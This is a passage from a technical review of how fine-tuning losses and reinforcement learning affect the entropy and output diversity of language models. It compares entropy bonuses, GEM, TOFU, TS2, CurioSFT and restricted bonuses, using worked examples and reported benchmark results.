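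Solutions can also differ in method. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) counts the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations among 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem. In the cookie problem, 4 × 2, 8 × 12, 96 ÷ 16 is one sequence and 24 ÷ 16, 1.5 × 4 is another. The longer the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the fewer distinct sequences it produced. The number of distinct final answers also fell, but that part of the collapse is an improvement, because each problem has only one correct answer and every additional answer is an error.

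In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) report the broadest test of variety in wording. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions. On short writing prompts, the models' Self-BLEU scores, which are higher when outputs are more alike, rose from 8–32 to 36–47. A judge model also rated the quality of all six models' writing higher after fine-tuning, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

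### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

We can't tell the two kinds of loss apart by entropy. The table shows two changes to Policy A for the cookie problem that lower its entropy by about the same amount.

| Answer | Policy A | Mistakes removed | Second method suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen, 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 per batch, times 4 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
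| 3 cookies (wrong) | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 cookies (wrong) | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| **Entropy (nats)** | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| **Verifier risk** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Effective number of correct methods** | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.42 |

The chain rule splits the entropy into parts that behave differently. With verifier risk $\epsilon$,

$$H = h(\epsilon) + (1-\epsilon)\,H_{\text{correct}} + \epsilon\, H_{\text{wrong}}$$

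where $H_{\text{correct}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the entropies among correct and among wrong answers. A developer who wants reliable and varied answers wants a low $\epsilon$ and a high $H_{\text{correct}}$. Both are easy to estimate from samples that a verifier has sorted, but most papers report only the total or a measure like Self-BLEU, which has the same defect.

Pass@N doesn't help either, because on each problem it depends only on the total probability of the correct answers. Policy A and the policy in the last column have the same pass@N for every N. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports a practical example in which two post-training methods moved three diversity measures in opposite directions, while pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K showed no effect beyond noise. This weakens the well-known counter-evidence from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025),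 which reports no consistent diversity collapse in models trained by reinforcement learning, on the grounds that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. Those models evidently still found correct answers, but may have reached them in fewer ways.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) compares a game-playing model's entropy with the highest entropy possible at the same accuracy, to try to separate the harmless part of the fall in entropy from the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, diversity fell much faster than accuracy rose, mostly in the first few passes over the data, so better play doesn't explain the whole drop. Some of the rest may still be harmless, since entropy also falls below that maximum when a model's errors concentrate on fewer bad moves.

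### Why a uniform entropy bonus adds the wrong variety

*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus that subtracts $\gamma H$ from the loss at every token. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The bonus raised entropy from 0.31 to 0.36 nats but did not improve pass@32. Average accuracy fell from 48.5 to 48.1 per cent on mathematics and from 51.3 to 50.4 per cent on three tests of general knowledge and science.

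They also found the strength hard to set. Small values barely changed entropy, 0.06 looked reasonable, and from 0.08 upwards entropy exploded and training became unstable. The gradient suggests why. For a token that isn't in the demonstration, cross-entropy pushes the logit down by $p_k$ and the bonus pushes it by $-\gamma p_k(\log p_k + H)$. The sum is positive whenever

$$p_k < e^{-H-1/\gamma}$$

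so training raises every token below this level, whatever it is. If one token is always right, the loss is lowest when all the others sit exactly at this level. Each of them then has a minute probability, but there are about 152,000 of them.

| Bonus strength $\gamma$ | Total probability of the other tokens | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 11% | 1.6 |
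| 0.10 | 24% | 3.4 |

The jump between 0.06 and 0.08 falls where Wang, Gu and colleagues saw training break down. The match may be partly coincidence, because the calculation lets the logits at each position vary freely and real training stops long before it reaches the minimum.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, saw the same increase in tail probabilities. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with an entropy bonus, and 0.1 worked best of the three strengths they tried. In a sample about Atlantis, the model broke off into word fragments and stray symbols.

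An entropy penalty has the opposite problem. Suppose one good token has probability 0.6, another good token has 0.3, and a thousand junk tokens share the remaining 0.1. In a small training step, the penalty raises the first token's probability, with 69 per cent of the increase coming from the other good token and 31 per cent from the junk. An entropy bonus reverses these flows, so nearly a third of the probability it takes from the first token goes to junk.

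The penalty's mistake does no harm when the model has a single attempt, but a bonus is meant to help over many attempts, and adding junk outputs doesn't do that. Wang, Gu and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which removes most tail tokens. If the added entropy was mainly in the tail, their samples would hardly have changed, which is consistent with their unchanged pass@32.

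### Losses that ease off once the demonstrated token leads

Instead of adding entropy, a loss can stop removing it so soon. Li, Chen and colleagues call their version Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM). Cross-entropy corresponds to a divergence that averages over the data's outputs. GEM starts from the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the model's outputs, and subtracts an entropy term:

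$$\min_f \; \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, p) - \gamma H(f), \qquad \text{with solution } f \propto p^{\beta}, \quad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

Here $p$ is the demonstrator's distribution and $f$ is the model's. Computing this divergence requires the demonstrator's probabilities for any output the model might write, which are unknown. Li, Chen and colleagues avoid needing these probabilities by using a game between the model and a sharpened copy of itself.

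Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM, although formulated as a game, has the same gradient as a much simpler loss, cross-entropy with the logits divided by $\beta$. Training therefore fits the model to the demonstrations at temperature $\beta$, and the user then samples from it at a higher temperature. With $\beta = 0.7$ and demonstrations that split 70/30 between two tokens, the model learns a 64/36 split.

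If only one token ever appears in a given context, GEM still ends in certainty, but it gets there more slowly. Klypa and Cherednichenko strengthen this effect in their own loss, TOFU (short for "tempered focal"). They multiply GEM's gradient by a weight from focal loss, a method from computer vision that plays down examples a network already gets right. The weight is

$$(1-p)^{c} - c\,p\,(1-p)^{c-1}\log p$$

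where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token and $c$ sets the strength.

*SED-SFT* adds the term $(p - \tfrac12)^2$ at some positions to pull the demonstrated token's probability $p$ towards one half. Together with cross-entropy, its upward push on that token's logit is $(1-p)^2(1+2p)$. This is never negative, so the term only slows the approach to certainty and never pulls the probability back down to one half.

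The next table compares the push on the demonstrated token's logit when there is one competing token. It uses $\beta = 0.7$ for GEM and TOFU, and $c = 2$ for TOFU as an illustration.

| Loss | Demonstrated token at 0.1 | Demonstrated token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Entropy bonus, $\gamma = 0.06$ | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| GEM | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| *SED-SFT*, where its term applies | 0.97 | 0.03 |
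| TOFU | 1.17 | 0.001 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Entropy penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the losses designed for diversity, the model learns surprising tokens at full speed and nearly stops learning once the demonstrated token is much more likely than the alternatives. The entropy penalty instead slows learning on surprising tokens and keeps raising the demonstrated token's probability after it is well ahead.

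GEM works well when users draw many samples. Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 instruction examples, and the model's entropy was 0.76 nats with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, the two methods had almost the same pass@1 (32.6 and 32.7 per cent), but GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5 to 82.5 per cent. On GSM8K, GEM raised accuracy from 49.7 to 51.3 per cent with greedy decoding and from 67.3 to 69.5 per cent with a majority vote over 16 samples.

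However, they sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6. If both had reached the training optimum, sampling GEM at 0.6 would be equivalent to sampling the cross-entropy model at 0.86. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a higher temperature would bring in junk tokens, and Klypa and Cherednichenko add that fine-tuning stops before the optimum, so the two models differ by more than temperature. Neither paper reports results for cross-entropy at its best temperature for each number of samples, which would settle the question.

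GEM is also less selective than intended. It is meant to protect a plausible alternative, such as "tea" when the demonstration has "coffee", but a sharpened copy of the model puts more weight on the strongest competitor and almost none on the tail. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, when the demonstration shows the first token, the other good token loses probability 78 per cent as fast as under cross-entropy, and the junk token 55 per cent as fast.

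Klypa and Cherednichenko's results for OLMo-2-13B on short writing prompts are typical of the six models they tested:

| Training | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Judged quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 |

λ-PR, an earlier diversity loss, has by far the best diversity score and the worst writing. TOFU recovers most of the lost variety for 0.2 points of quality. In mathematics it costs more. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems solved at least once from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent, but the average success rate of a single sample fell from 60.1 to 46.8. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe success rates as stagnant or slightly lower, which is fair for their other results but not for this one.

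### Choosing the tokens

Some steps in a worked solution can continue in several good ways, but others have only one correct continuation, such as the 6 after "96 ÷ 16 =". Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with the bonus restricted to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. The average on the three general tests was 52.3 per cent, compared with 50.4 for the uniform bonus and 51.3 for no bonus. Their explanation is that low-entropy tokens are often facts, names and numbers, while high-entropy tokens are often connecting words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a solution can branch.

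Their full method, CurioSFT, replaces the bonus with a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model sampled at a higher temperature. At each token, the teacher's temperature aims to raise the entropy $H$ by

$$\Delta = \frac{0.5}{1 + e^{-2(H - 1.2)}}$$

This is 0.04 nats where the model is nearly certain and 0.46 nats at an entropy of 2.4. The loss then pulls the model towards the teacher.

| Training | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics | General tests |
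|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2% | 40.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| Uniform bonus | 0.36 | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 53.7% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 54.2% |

GEM added seven times as much entropy as the uniform bonus and still scored higher on both sets of tests, so the placement of entropy evidently matters more than the amount. CurioSFT's score on the general tests fell to 52.2 when the teacher temperature was fixed at 1.3 for every token, which supports treating tokens selectively. Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the model's entropy in the first row, which complicates the account of collapse. DeepSeek-R1's long, exploratory solutions are probably less predictable than the base model's own.

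Raising the teacher's temperature keeps the tokens in the same order but can still shift probability to junk tokens. Wang, Gu and colleagues argue that keeping the order means the added variety is all valid, but in the example with a thousand junk tokens, a temperature of 1.1, the lowest they allow, raises the junk's share from 10 to 19 per cent. CurioSFT probably works despite this because a capable model has much less junk than in the example, and top-p removes much of the rest.

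*SED-SFT* instead applies its term only to the 30 per cent of positions where the two most probable tokens have the lowest total probability. Trained this way, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote more varied solutions to competition problems than it did with cross-entropy, with a Self-BLEU of 35.6 compared with 43.1. Its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was slightly lower after fine-tuning, at 22.0 compared with 22.3 per cent, but higher after subsequent reinforcement learning, at 37.7 compared with 35.7. Applying the term at every position gave 35.1. The gain depends heavily on the settings, and averages only 0.2 points over the six combinations that *SED-SFT* lists.

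### Keeping the head and suppressing the tail

Xu and colleagues formalize the distinction between good alternatives and junk. In their definition, a next-token distribution has the right kind of diversity if at least $m$ tokens, including the demonstrated one, each have a probability of at least $\epsilon_{\text{head}}$, and all the others together have at most $\epsilon_{\text{tail}}$. They require $m$ to be at least 2, so a distribution that puts all its probability on one token never qualifies. This requirement suits the first word of a solution but not the number after "96 ÷ 16 =", where meeting it means keeping a wrong token likely.

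TS2 adds a tail term to the sparsemax loss and decodes with softmax. The sparsemax loss stops lowering an alternative's logit once it is one below the demonstrated token's. With two tokens, that gap gives a softmax split of 73 to 27. But the alternative has then left the sparsemax support, so the tail term starts lowering its logit instead. When only the demonstrated token remains in the support, the tail term is cross-entropy multiplied by the tail term's weight. TS2 therefore preserves alternatives whose logits are close to the demonstrated token's, but only slows the loss of weaker ones.

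The results for different weights on Llama-3.1-8B fit this interpretation. The win rate compares the best of 32 samples, as chosen by a reward model, with GPT-4's answers.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.8% | 17.8 |
| GEM | 31.5% | 20.3 |
| TS2, tail weight 0.25 | 33.1% | 23.8 |
| TS2, tail weight 1 | 30.4% | 18.1 |
| TS2, tail weight 5 | 25.3% | 13.4 |

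At a weight of 1, TS2 is nearly the same as cross-entropy. When Xu and colleagues removed the tail term, diversity scores rose sharply and the win rate collapsed. When asked for a single-digit number, the model gave similar probabilities to "42", "125" and many irrelevant tokens. They warn that standard diversity measures give higher scores to this kind of noise.

Some of the TS2 paper's own tests also reward random guessing. The paper reports that TS2 scores 88.9 per cent on six general benchmarks when any of 32 attempts may be right, compared with 75.7 per cent for GEM. Most of those benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model guessing at random among four options would score 99.99 per cent by that standard.

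### Producing only valid outputs and producing all of them

There is also a theoretical reason to expect tension between the two aims. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a learner that sees random strings from an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages but sees no examples of invalid strings. It is consistent if, with enough data, it outputs only new valid strings. It has breadth if it can output every valid string it hasn't seen.

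Breadth and consistency are each easy to achieve alone. A learner that might output anything has breadth, and a consistent learner exists for every countable list of candidate languages, with an error that falls exponentially in the number of examples. But Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no learner that writes one token at a time can achieve both unless the examples would eventually be enough to identify the language, which they are not for most interesting lists.

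For example, suppose the strings are the whole numbers. In one candidate language every number is valid, and each of the other candidates forbids exactly one. Seeing a number in the data shows that it is valid, but after any amount of data, some numbers still haven't appeared. A learner that outputs all the unseen numbers may produce the forbidden one, and a learner that withholds one may omit a valid number.

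The theorem concerns supports, so it doesn't limit verifier risk directly. A model that gives the forbidden number a probability of one in a trillion counts as a failure, even though users would almost never see that output. A softmax model has breadth automatically and is consistent only if every string is valid. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that is almost always right and still varied. The failure occurs because a learner that sees only correct examples can't tell a rare answer from a wrong one, and this problem carries over to fine-tuning. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are both achievable for every countable list if the learner also sees examples of invalid strings.

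### How far the two aims are compatible in practice

A loss that lowered the probability of wrong outputs while keeping the correct ones varied should improve results whether the model gets one attempt or many.

| Loss and test | One attempt, cross-entropy → new loss | Many attempts, cross-entropy → new loss |
|---|---|---|
| GEM, HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 → 32.6% | 75.5 → 82.5% |
| TS2, HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 → 32.8% | 72.6 → 87.0% |
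| TS2, HumanEval, Qwen2-7B | 44.9 → 42.2% | 86.6 → 91.5% |
| TOFU, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.1 → 46.8% | 81.7 → 88.0% |

Only TS2 on Llama clearly improves both. Even that result is uncertain, because the two groups measured 24.6 and 32.7 per cent for cross-entropy with the same model, data set and sampling settings, a difference as large as the gain. CurioSFT is better evidence that the aims can be achieved together. It raises average accuracy by 2.5 points and has higher entropy than cross-entropy training, though the gain is modest and the method is more elaborate.

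Scattered junk is relatively easy to remove because each of its tokens is improbable. Training with GEM can keep the head of the distribution broad, and top-p sampling can remove the tail during generation. Li, Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran their tests this way. A uniform entropy penalty is a poor substitute for this combination if variety matters, because it also narrows the head, and above $\lambda = 1$ it makes even an equal split between two good tokens unstable.

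Plausible mistakes are harder to handle. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the mistaken "12" in "4 × 12 = 48" and 0.5 to the correct token. Every definition above puts the mistake in the head of the distribution. GEM slows the decline in its probability, and a selective bonus may raise it because the position has high entropy. Choosing tokens by entropy works when uncertainty reflects freedom of wording or method, but not when it reflects ignorance, because a model unsure whether to multiply by 12 or 24 can have similar probabilities to one choosing between two good opening words.

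The missing information has to come from outside the distribution. A developer could sample several solutions to the cookie problem, run the verifier on them, and lower the probability of only those it rejects. That would make the 48-cookie mistake less likely without penalizing the 1.5-cookie solution. The rejected samples are also the invalid examples that the theorem on breadth requires.

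## Entropy control when fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model samples several answers to a problem, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less. This objective has no entropy term, but entropy falls during training, often so far that the model stops improving. Researchers therefore mostly try to keep entropy up. An entropy bonus is the obvious way to do this, but it has worked poorly for language models.

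### What rewards add to demonstrations

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the model's answers to the same prompt. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If each whole answer had its own logit, a training step would on average change that logit by the answer's probability times its advantage. Policy B answers the cookie problem correctly 53 per cent of the time, so its correct answers have an advantage of 0.47 and its wrong answers have an advantage of −0.53.

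| Answer | Probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen, 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 (demonstrated) | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 per batch, times 4 (right) | 0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| 48 ÷ 16 = 3 (wrong) | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.21 |
| 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 (wrong) | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Unlike cross-entropy, rewards raise the probability of the 1.5-cookie solution, and they act most strongly to lower the probability of the model's most common mistake. The verifier supplies the information about correctness that an entropy penalty lacks, so there is much less need for the penalty.

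### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall by a covariance. If a step changes each logit by $\eta$ times the advantage $A$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p(y),\, A(y)\big)$$

This follows from the gradient of the entropy $H$ with respect to the logit of an answer with probability $p$, which is $-p(\log p + H)$. Because the average of $\log p$ is $-H$, the term in parentheses is the difference between $\log p$ and its average. Entropy falls when the more probable answers have the higher advantages and rises when the less probable ones do.

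Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and only one is right. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8, the covariance is 0.22, and a step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers entropy from 0.500 to 0.478 nats. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2, the covariance is −0.22, and the same step raises entropy to 0.522 nats. With further steps, entropy rises until the two answers are equally likely, then falls towards zero as the model becomes certain of the right one.

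Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, probably because a well-pretrained model already tends to give right answers more probability (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*).

Losing entropy does no harm if the probability comes from wrong answers. But the ordinary policy gradient also concentrates probability among right ones, because its push is proportional to an answer's probability. Take two right answers at 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.2. The pushes on the right answers are 0.12 and 0.04, although the verifier rewards both equally. If the logits move freely in small steps, then by the time the wrong answer is down to 0.01, the right answers are at about 0.90 and 0.09. (With the update assumed in the covariance formula, they would keep their ratio of three to one.)

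Wang and colleagues, who located the change of sign at $e^{-H}$, tested their account by leaving some tokens out of the updates. Entropy rose without limit when they left out tokens with probability above $e^{-H}$ in rewarded answers, and fell steadily when they left out those below it.

Chen and colleagues found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that entropy fell under random rewards. The covariance formula predicts constant entropy in this case because it leaves out clipping, which caps each token's change in probability.

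Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to runs without entropy control, $R = -a e^{H} + b$, where $R$ is accuracy and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Since $e^H$ is the effective support size, accuracy in these runs rose linearly as the effective number of next tokens shrank. Rewards drove both changes, so this relationship is not an argument for an entropy penalty. Cui and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that the model trades entropy for accuracy and that accuracy stops at $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero.

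Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for softmax policies whose logits are free parameters, the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, so it learns nothing further, even if that answer is wrong.

### Why the usual bonus works poorly

Entropy bonuses have worked well in games and robotics, where there are few actions. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the learner also receives an entropy bonus $\lambda H$. The best policy then has probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it picks an unrewarded action 0.04 per cent of the time if there are ten actions, but 87 per cent of the time if there are 151,936, the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary.

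Shen's general bound contains the same effect. For answers of up to $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and $M$ best answers, the bonus can cost up to

$$\lambda\,(T \log K - \log M)$$

in expected reward. The cost grows with vocabulary and length, and shrinks as good answers become more common. The bound shows the direction of the problem but not its size. With Shen's own settings of $\lambda = 0.002$ and 3,072 tokens it comes to about 73, although the reward for an answer can't exceed 1.

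A simulation with 100,000 actions gives more direct evidence. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *TRE* that small leaks of probability into the tail accumulate over a long answer, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation with a given result. An entropy bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points when answers were limited to 32 tokens, and by 64.1 points, to zero, when the limit was 512. On MATH, bonuses of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved results at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried worsened them at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

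The workable range of coefficients for the entropy bonus is also narrow. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without trouble at a coefficient of 0.001, but at 0.005 entropy exploded within 40 steps. The distribution of the first token became almost uniform over the vocabulary, and the answers became meaningless strings.

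It is odd that a bonus coefficient of 0.005 was enough to make the model produce noise. Average entropy per token can't exceed 11.9 nats, so the bonus for noise is at most 0.06, far less than the reward for a right answer. The objective doesn't favour noise, so the training process must have caused it. One possible reason is that when the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and only the bonus affects the update. Jiang and colleagues point to a chain reaction, in which one odd token makes the model less certain about the next.

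The right strength for an entropy bonus also depends on the training data. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral trained its first reasoning models. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell despite the bonus when the training problems were all mathematical. When the researchers added programming problems and kept the same coefficient, entropy exploded, and they dropped the bonus.

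### Spreading probability inside a plausible set

Shen, Jiang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all use the same remedy. They choose a set of plausible tokens at each position, rescale the model's probabilities for those tokens to sum to one, and reward the entropy of the rescaled distribution.

The methods choose the set of tokens in different ways. Shen's method, AEnt, drops a fixed share of the vocabulary, starting with the least probable tokens. Jiang and colleagues keep the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability and apply the bonus only at the positions in each answer where entropy is highest. Huang and colleagues tried the two most probable tokens (TRE-K) and the smallest set with a total probability of 99 per cent (TRE-P).

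In the earlier example, two good tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a thousand junk tokens share the remaining 0.1. Of the probability that a bonus restricted to the top two tokens takes from the leading token, 7 per cent goes to junk, compared with nearly a third for an unrestricted bonus. Some still goes to junk because lowering the leading token's logit raises the probability of every token outside the set. A set covering 99 per cent of the probability would include most of the junk, so TRE-P works only if the tail is small to begin with.

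The table gives average accuracy in per cent for single sampled answers.

| Method and test | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt, six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues, five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| TRE-P, Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| TRE-P, MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

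The gains are small but consistent. Shen's are somewhat overstated, because each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average test score. Jiang and colleagues report a larger gain for majority voting, from 48.7 to 54.6 per cent, but about 4.7 of the 5.9 points come from solving seven more problems across two 30-problem competitions.

It isn't clear that AEnt's gain comes from the set. Taken literally, its settings for this model keep 67 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 102,000 tokens, far too many for all of them to be plausible continuations. AEnt also adjusts the bonus during training, raising it when the entropy within the set drops below 0.15 nats and lowering it when the entropy exceeds 0.24. In Shen's comparison, a constant coefficient gave similar scores but let entropy and answer length increase sharply.

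The results for TRE are better evidence that a small set matters. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 66.3 to 65.0 per cent when Huang and colleagues enlarged TRE-K's set from two tokens to ten, and from 67.0 to 65.7 per cent when they raised the total probability covered by TRE-P's set from 99 to 99.9 per cent. But a fixed set of two rewards the model for keeping a second option even when only one is correct, as after "96 ÷ 16 =". Under TRE-K, the average probability of the top token dropped to about 0.67 midway through training on Countdown. TRE-P avoids most of this problem because its set shrinks to one token when that token has nearly all the probability, which switches the bonus off.

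These methods are a practical version of controlling support, because they don't require counting the outputs with non-zero probability or making the model assign true zeros. The set serves as a proxy for the support of a good demonstrator, and the bonus spreads probability within it while mostly leaving the tail unchanged. But as with any threshold, the set admits plausible mistakes, such as the 12 in "4 × 12 = 48", and the bonus then helps preserve their probability.

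The verifier makes this tolerable. When a protected mistake appears in the samples, the verifier rejects the answers that contain it, and the mistake's probability falls again. A selective bonus in supervised fine-tuning has no such correction because the model never generates the mistake during training, so the bonus preserves alternatives without testing them.

### What higher entropy buys

Entropy can also be kept high without a bonus, by restraining updates on selected tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for Cui and colleagues' code, reports results for KL-Cov, which restrains updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher than with plain GRPO.

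Rastogi and colleagues instead raised the upper clipping limit. The usual limit lets a token's probability grow by 20 per cent in one round, which holds back rare tokens most. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.06 after ten rounds at that limit, compared with 0.12 at a limit of 28 per cent. They adjusted the limit by hand between 26 and 28 per cent to keep entropy steady. This agrees with the analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

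Petrenko and colleagues control entropy by changing the advantages. The version they tested, REPO-R, gives rare tokens extra credit in right answers and less blame in wrong ones. The adjustment is proportional to the size of the advantage, so unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it disappears when all the sampled answers get the same reward. Its strength doubles whenever entropy is below its starting level, halves whenever entropy is above that level, and can change sign.

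The experiments used Qwen3 models trained on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90 per cent of their entropy, while those trained with REPO-R kept theirs steady and scored higher. Across checkpoints, accuracy also rose with the total entropy accumulated during training, but part of that correlation arises because both grow as training goes on.

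A test with two tasks in a row is more convincing. Petrenko and colleagues trained some models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and others in the reverse order. Models trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those trained with REPO-R kept learning. This benefit matters less to a developer who plans no further training. Low entropy may still be a problem for users, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse are also more poorly calibrated.

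Numerical imprecision caused some of the entropy collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, and Petrenko and colleagues found that this made tokens hit the upper clipping limit more often and the lower one less often. After they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, a method with a raised upper limit went from losing entropy to gaining it rapidly.

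Their best AppWorld scores came from RLOO, an algorithm with no entropy term. It uses each batch of samples for a single update, so the model always learns from answers it would currently give. With the more precise format, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 79 per cent of the normal test tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones. RLOO lost considerably less entropy than GRPO, but it runs more slowly because every update has to wait for new samples.
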